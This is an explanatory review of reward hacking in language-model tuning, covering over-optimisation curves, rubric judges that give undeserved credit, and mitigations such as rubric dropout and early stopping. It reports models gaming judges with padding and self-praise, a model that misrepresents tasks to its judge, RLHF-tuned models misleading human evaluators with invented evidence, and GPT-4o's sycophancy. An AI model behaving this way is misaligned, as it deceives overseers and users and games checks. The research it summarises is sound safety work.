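Engineers can also recover some variety without training. In verbalized sampling, they ask the model for several answers, typically five, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model gives its most typical joke when asked for just one, but something closer to the range of jokes it learned in pre-training when asked for a distribution.

Verbalized sampling reportedly produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories in which Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses during a dance. On Tulu 3, diversity after DPO fell to 10.8% with direct prompting but stayed at around 30% with verbalized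 sampling.

People also noticed a difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five gives nearly the whole gain. The probabilities help more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones after the plain request and 87.2% after a verbalized version. The original verbalized prompt, which puts the instructions in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), reached only 77.6%, but a plain request placed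 there reached only 76.3%. These results don't necessarily conflict with the gains on poems and stories, because listing correct answers is a different task. Verbalized sampling can also lower the quality of the answers, especially with smaller models, and quality falls if the prompt asks for too many at once.

Smaller changes to the prompt are harder to evaluate. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with five prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the outputs more widely in embedding space. With the poet prompt, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The poet prompt made the wording of the outputs more varied without clearly adding new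 ideas.

### When less variety is acceptable

Tuning is meant to remove some variety. In the earlier toy example with five outputs, half of the base model's texts were worthless, and moderate tuning cut that share to 3%. Diversity scores can fall when bad texts disappear, so returning to the base model's score isn't a sensible goal in itself.

Answers to a factual question need only differ in wording, and one that differs in meaning is often wrong. Less variety on TruthfulQA may therefore be an improvement. The same goes for translations, and for formats such as legal notices, where readers want the usual wording. DARLING's diversity reward would be harmful in such cases unless the quality scores for wrong answers were reliably close to zero.

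Variety matters more when people compare or combine a model's outputs, such as when they brainstorm or use it to write training data. It can also matter when each user sees only one text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Someone reading all the stories would notice the repetition, even though each writer could be satisfied with their own.

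## How models exploit the score

Tuning can narrow a model's output even when the reward is accurate. When the reward is inaccurate, tuning can also make the text worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers detect this kind of reward hacking by comparing the proxy reward, which they use in training, with a reference reward, which they keep out of it. The reference reward is a more trusted score, such as ratings by experts or a stronger judge. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference reward stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the proxy. This happened with the model that Baldo and colleagues tuned on Reddit votes.

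A reference reward that merely rises more slowly than the proxy is less worrying. Suppose the proxy equals quality plus random noise. A program that picks texts with a high proxy reward then partly picks lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both parts are normally distributed,

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

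If the noise in the proxy score has the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, on average. This kind of noise wastes effort, but quality still rises when the score does. Quality can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the texts it scores highest.

### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring the fall takes so many ratings that collecting them from people would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the small reward models and used the large one as the reference reward.

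They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. With R as the gain in reference reward, best-of-n selection follows

R = d · (α − β · d)

and reinforcement learning follows

R = d · (α − β · log d)

where the researchers fit α and β separately for each method and reward model. Close to the base model, the α term dominates and quality rises. Further away, the β term takes over. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

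The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 in this example are invented, but the divergences come from the usual best-of-n formula.

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gain in reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here, choosing the highest-scoring of 60,000 samples is hardly better than choosing from 4. The first 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain, so stopping early loses little, but selecting from all 60,000 loses a third of the peak gain.

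The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues note that it probably doesn't hold very close to the base model, where its slope would be infinite. They chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

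"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term, which captures the eventual fall in true quality, mainly to texts unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection and training then favour answers so long that this is no longer true. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which fits this explanation. More labels also help, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

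A language model with 6 billion parameters started at a higher quality than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the base model. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the base model than best-of-n did for the same gain. KL divergence, which measures this distance, is therefore a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

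### Later results on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for other methods, such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fits them about as well as that formula does, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its logarithm.

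Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one can optimise with a given number of comparisons. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller of the two, the gain grows with √K, i.e. with d, as in the early part of the older curves. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the base model gains nothing.

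This limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M texts, and the labels give no information about any others. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of those 2M texts. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of many random texts grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

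Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and much smaller models as proxies. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line explained only 57%. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The formula predicts where the gains end but not the fall afterwards. The researchers tested it only with best-of-n and with a reweighting of finished samples, so nobody knows yet how well it predicts actual training or human ratings.

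### Grader, standard and rater

In all these experiments, the stand-in's score counts as the truth. They therefore only measure how a learned reward departs from its labels, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also depart from what people want. For open-ended text, a model can exploit three different faults:

- The grader misapplies the standard. A rubric asks for an explanation of a drug's risks, and the judge gives credit to an answer that only mentions them.
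- The standard omits something. The judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric lists facts to include and never penalises padding.
- The rater is misled. The people whose judgements define the standard approve of a text that they would reject if they had more time or knowledge.

The right fix depends on which fault is responsible. A more accurate judge can't repair a gap in the rubric, and neither a better judge nor a longer rubric helps if the experts behind them were misled.

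### Judges that misapply a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study from May 2026, separates faults in the judge from faults in the rubric. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub. They trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, keeping everything else the same.

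The reference reward came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the proxy. Only the judges differ, so any gap between the proxy and reference rewards must come from how they apply the rubrics. On answers from the untuned model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

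Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, so the true rate is probably higher.

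| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21% | between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the proxy reward rose steeply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the model had newly "learned". This rejection rate rises partly because genuine improvements run out, so errors make up more of what is new. With the strong judge, the rejection rate did not trend upward and the two rewards stayed close together. When the weak-judge medical run was repeated with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, there was a similar rise of about 25 points, so the larger models didn't avoid the problem.

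Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, confirm that the weak judge's later rewards did not reflect real improvement. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says the model lost a quarter of its gain, but the figures in its table give about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score was 0.316 at step 450.

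An engineer could easily have missed the difference between these judges because their accuracy scores were close. Against medical experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel models, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. On the untuned model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it produced about seven times as many exploited criteria. Although the researchers measured these ratios in slightly different ways, the increase suggests that training makes a judge's errors more common than they were in any test beforehand.

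### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence without mentioning the subject, and another model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. An answer might recommend stopping a drug but not say how quickly, when the criterion asks for both.
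- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. It inferred a claim from context, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely. It accepted a related concept in place of the right one, or gave credit because the answer was on the right topic.

These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects. The weak judge made more errors of every type. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking text against a rubric, which seems plausible, although models also described and sorted the errors.

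All three types reward text that almost meets a requirement. For example, a model can mention a topic vaguely and get credit for the specific claim the criterion requires. A criterion that states one requirement precisely is probably harder to exploit this way than one that joins several with "and".

### A diagnostic from the model's own probabilities

Having three large models grade every criterion throughout training is expensive. The Scale researchers propose a cheaper check, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the tuned model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they compute how probable the same model finds these answers with and without the rubric in view:

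gap = average of ( log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with the rubric )

If tokens are typically half as probable without the rubric, the gap is −0.69. As the model learns in training to write text that meets the rubric without seeing it, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the model instead learns to write text that gets credit from a weak judge without meeting the rubric, the gap stops shrinking.

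In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's own reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so an engineer watching only that reward would have seen no sign to stop.

The check depends on the model writing good answers when it can see the rubric. The panel gave the untuned model's medical answers 0.75 when the model's prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38, so most of the model's existing ability to meet the standard remained unused. In normal use, nobody has a rubric ready for each new question.

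However, the gap only measures how far the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is a good measure of quality. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even as the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

### Rubrics that leave something out

The researchers had the same three panel models compare the tuned and untuned models' answers to 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the tuned model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untuned model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers without rubrics, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows these ratings for the run with the strong judge, along with ratings of the same model's answers to HealthBench questions.

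| Quality | Before tuning | After tuning | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain. The tuned model met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The model met slightly fewer of the criteria about errors and unwanted content.

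The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers that met more of a prompt's inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims because they made more claims overall, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Whether this makes the answers worse depends on the reader. A patient who acts on every sentence is worse off with three errors in thirty claims than with one in ten.

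The preference for the untuned model also depends on the judges' instructions. When there is no rubric, the researchers instruct the judge to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with these instructions will naturally mark down a model whose answers have tripled in length. No physician compared the answers, and each configuration was trained only once. Still, the same decline appeared with all three panel models, and conciseness and relevance surely matter in medical advice.

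A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the tuned model's answer won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Judges that reason before scoring

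If weak judges are part of the problem, a judge that writes out an analysis before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in Scale's study. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train a series of small Qwen3 models as judges, some of which scored directly while others reasoned first. They then tuned three small language models on these judges' scores.

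Training with the direct judges produced the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. The tuned models eventually got close to the full 9 points from the judge they trained on, while the reference score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty or rubrics from the reference judge.

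With the reasoning judges, the reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. This would usually count as a success, because the proxy and the reference improved together. But when the researchers read the outputs of a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had mostly stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text that misrepresented the task to the judge and claimed that its own answer was good. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs that they inspected.

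The approach also worked on a judge that played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the model slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, which are far more capable. The researchers had already warned the reference judge against such outputs in its instructions, and strengthening the warnings didn't help. The other two tuned models didn't do nearly as well on the benchmark, so the result isn't inevitable.

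How the judges were trained suggests an explanation. Only judges that had imitated the reference judge's written reasoning led to high scores from the reference judge. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without seeing that reasoning, led to the familiar rise and fall in those scores. Judges that imitated much shorter reasoning also did worse. A judge that learns to imitate the reference judge's reasoning probably also learns its blind spots, so a text that misleads one will often mislead the other.

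Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict how differently training with the two kinds of judge would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference, the best direct judge with rubrics scored 89.7 and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. The reference reward failed along with the proxy, so only reading the outputs revealed the problem.

### People who approve of wrong answers

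Training a model can also make human judgements, the obvious alternative reference, less reliable. To measure this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known answers, because nobody can prove that a reader was wrong about an essay. In their main task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question, and argues for its choice. They used PPO to tune a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences.

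Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Tuning barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the rate at which people accepted their answers by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward and 9.4 with the second.

| | Before tuning | Tuned on verdicts | Before tuning | Tuned on general preferences |
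|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' decisions that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

After the model was tuned on verdicts, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than random guessing would have. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, consistent but untrue arguments, and subtle mistakes about cause and effect. Nothing in the training data or instructions directed it to do this. More convincing arguments received higher rewards, and the reward did not reliably reflect whether they were also correct.

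The time limit probably explains some of the effect. A typical person takes about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument instead of checking it against the text. But raters paid by the piece often work quickly too, as the labellers who rewarded copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' study seem to have done. An expert who reads a long report once, without looking up its sources, also relies largely on the report's own argument.

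### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chatbot users can reward bad behavior without being mistaken about any fact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and says the model's memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the problem in some cases.

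A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since people click it right after reading and may like an answer for agreeing with them. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A person who gets bad advice about a business plan may find out months later, too late for their rating to reflect it.

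Most of OpenAI's checks favoured the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. But the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether people liked the answers, so it was unlikely to show that this was the problem. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a modest change in the reward reached a very large audience.

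### Typical signs in the text

The signs of reward hacking depend on the reward. Models tuned on automatic metrics tend to produce text that any reader would find odd, such as the mention of stale buns in Sun and colleagues' medical passage. Optimizing these metrics too far naturally leads to repetition and strange wording.

When a model exploits a learned reward or judge, the most common sign is longer answers. In Scale's medical runs, answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one. For methods like DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length during training didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A model that can't gain by writing more can still exploit other errors in the reward,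 so normal length doesn't prove that the text is sound.

In coverage without selection, the model mentions everything a rubric might ask for, adds disclaimers, and gives minor points as much space as major ones. This often happens in long texts, but it can also occur in short ones. The sections that read like miniature papers in Li and colleagues' work on expert-aligned rubrics are an example. An editor can test for this by asking which sentences could be cut without loss.

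Flattery suggests that a model was rewarded by the person who asked, while self-praise suggests that it was rewarded by a judge model, because a user gains nothing from a paragraph explaining how well the answer meets all requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models added long self-assessments that fooled rubric judges. Such passages are easy to spot when reading the outputs, but not when looking only at the scores.

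Confident arguments for false claims are much harder to spot. Wen and colleagues point out that people can reject a bad text once they recognise it, so an exploit that only raises the proxy score does less harm than one that also misleads readers. Several of the other signs can also accompany real improvements. Labellers still preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' tuned model after a correction for length, and a patient may need a more complete medical answer.

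## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Engineers can start limiting reward hacking before training, when they decide how to check each criterion. A judge's mistake does more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation, where it only adds some noise, because the model learns to repeat whatever caused the mistake.

### Criteria that code can check

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei use code to check every criterion that has a definite answer. Suppose a history answer has to date the Peace of Westphalia to 1648. A language model only copies the year out of the answer, and a program compares it with 1648. The researchers don't show the model the correct year, because it might then report 1648 for an answer that gives no date. Their questions are about images, and they hide the image too, so that the model can't solve the problem itself and credit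 the solution to the answer. A judge scores the criteria that need judgement, using a reference text but not the image.

To test this, the researchers built 1,000 faulty responses of four kinds. The table shows how often each set-up gave undeserved credit to three of these kinds. The fourth kind, irrelevant responses, got credit only about 2% of the time in every set-up.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the checker |
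|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with answers and images hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct answers visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

The set-ups are about equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the advantage. But even the best set-up gave credit to 18% of the responses written to fool it.

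Code could check about 61% of the criteria in this project. The share would be much lower for an essay, since code can count words, find repeated passages and compare quotations with their source, but can't tell whether an argument is convincing. Simple checks are still useful against padding, the most common exploit. The Huawei researchers give no reward to a response that exceeds a length limit or gets stuck in a loop. Hiding the reference answer only suits criteria with one definite value. Judges that rated whole texts did better with a reference in the experiments described earlier.

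### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard during training is the KL penalty, which discourages exploits because they are often texts that the base model would rarely write. However, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty for an exploit can be close to zero if the reward's errors are sometimes enormous.

Imagine a policy that writes like the base model except in a small share p of its outputs, where it writes texts that the reward overrates by more than t. If the base model writes such texts with probability q, the divergence is

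KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result depends on how quickly q shrinks as t grows. Large errors become rare at least exponentially fast with a light tail (for example, q = e⁻ᵗ) and more slowly with a heavy tail (for example, q = 1/t²). The table shows the divergence at which the policy can raise its average reward by 2 in these two invented cases.

| Errors exploited | Heavy tail: share of outputs | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: share of outputs | Light tail: KL |
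|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 2% | 1.90 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 0.02% | 2.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same reward at an ever lower divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. Nearly all of its outputs are unchanged, so average quality is no better than before tuning. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 2. Kwa and colleagues prove that selection has the same weakness, because keeping only texts above a high enough reward yields texts no better than average when the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

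The two reward models tested seem to be light-tailed. One scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

A reward with an upper limit, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules out this particular failure but not reward hacking in general. In the toy example with five outputs, no reward exceeded 1, but quality still fell when the penalty was weak. Kwa and colleagues can guarantee good results for light tails only if the errors are independent of quality, which they think is usually false in practice.

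Experiments suggest that the penalty mostly delays reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares image generators tuned with and without it. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Training on several rewards at once delayed hacking and made it less severe, but a long enough run could still end in hacking, so the paper also recommends early stopping.

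### Early stopping

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how large a drop in answer quality early stopping could prevent. They tuned Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to separate benchmark questions. In the medical run, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

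Going back to the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) would have avoided the whole decline, but finding that checkpoint requires a reference reward. The researchers could afford to use Claude as the reference for periodic checks but not for every training output, because it cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

The highest checkpoint score in a tuning run is partly luck. If quality never changes during the run and each of 30 scores has an independent random error of about 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. An engineer who picks the checkpoint with the highest score should score it again on new prompts before reporting an improvement.

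### Ensembles and rubric dropout

Another approach is to average several reward models, which makes the reward harder to exploit. By the last section's formula for random noise, half of any gain in the score is real if noise and quality have equal variance. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the real share to 80%. But if the models have half of their error variance in common, the real share is only 62%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%.

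Reward models often make the same errors, as the trained translation metrics did. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports clear signs of hacking in an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all the models' scores kept rising, so disagreement between them gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

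Rubric dropout achieves some of the same effect with a single judge. At each training step, a program randomly removes some of each rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so that no answer gets a higher reward just because its criteria were easier. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Randomly removing criteria is meant to make exploits of a single criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 6 points because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organised"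 therefore gets a noisier signal than one whose answers are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Their results for the 8-billion-parameter model follow, with Claude's scores at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
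| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Runs with and without dropout peak at similar scores, so dropout mainly reduces the later decline. Stopping a run without dropout at its peak would give most of the same benefit. In science, the run with 50% dropout still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

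The medical gains may also be due to chance. The researchers trained most configurations only once, but they repeated the medical run with 50% dropout on a 4-billion-parameter model. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the run without dropout scored 23.2. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than the gap between the two dropout runs, so they are more convincing.

If a rubric states one requirement in three different ways, removing each criterion with an independent 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups at a time. This raised Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes.

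### Penalties for new exploits

Dropout works without anyone knowing what the model is exploiting. Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues propose, instead looks for exploits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent outputs along with their rewards. It looks for bad habits among the outputs that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit found under at least two prompts. A smaller judge then checks every new output against the list:

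reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Each penalty subtracts 0.5 points from a reply's score. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 between two texts means that readers prefer the better one 62% of the time. A reply that triggers four penalties loses 2 points, and a gap of that size corresponds to 88%. The program drops a penalty once no sampled output triggers it.

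The researchers tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, as a counsellor and as a story writer. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

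Unlike dropout, the penalties also raised the peaks, so early stopping wouldn't have given the same result. The penalties also show what the reward model scored highly. Without them, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalty list for stories includes "overblown cosmic-scale power creep", meaning plots that escalate until the whole universe is at stake.

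The penalties depend on the judgment of the model that writes them. Some target obvious faults, such as garbled text, but others target habits that some readers may like, such as sentimental epilogues. The same model, GLM 5.2, also graded both benchmarks. For counselling, the researchers had two other models grade the same conversations, and the advantage remained. They report no such check for the stories, so part of that gain could reflect GLM 5.2's preferences. The method can also only penalize an exploit after examples of it appear in the outputs.

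### Updating the judge

A more direct approach is to correct the source of the reward. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that engineers should check a reward on the current policy's outputs, not only on a fixed test set. In Meta Policy Optimization (2025), another model revises the judge's prompt during training. Scores from before and after any such revision aren't comparable. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the writing may have improved, or the new prompt may produce higher scores for the same text, so engineers should regrade some saved outputs with each new prompt.

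As noted earlier, updating the reward model with new human labels on the policy's current outputs can help, but it is slow and expensive. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a method that needs no new labels. Before each ordinary update on the old human comparisons, it adjusts the reward model to spread its scores more widely over the policy's current outputs. This may restore the reward model's ability to tell those outputs apart, but without new labels nothing confirms that the higher-scoring ones are better.

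Even well-targeted new data may not stop reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the exploits that their penalties had identified in counselling, each with a clean reply as the preferred one. They added these to about 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed (78.6%, up from 78.5%). A policy tuned on it still got worse after an initial improvement, mostly through different exploits. The pairs were built by a program, so people's judgements might work better. But the result suggests that one round of corrections mostly replaces one set of exploits with another.

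### A testbed with planted biases

Methods for detecting reward hacking are hard to evaluate because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known bias to the reward. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge grades an output normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the output has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers can then see when the total reward diverges from the normal grade.

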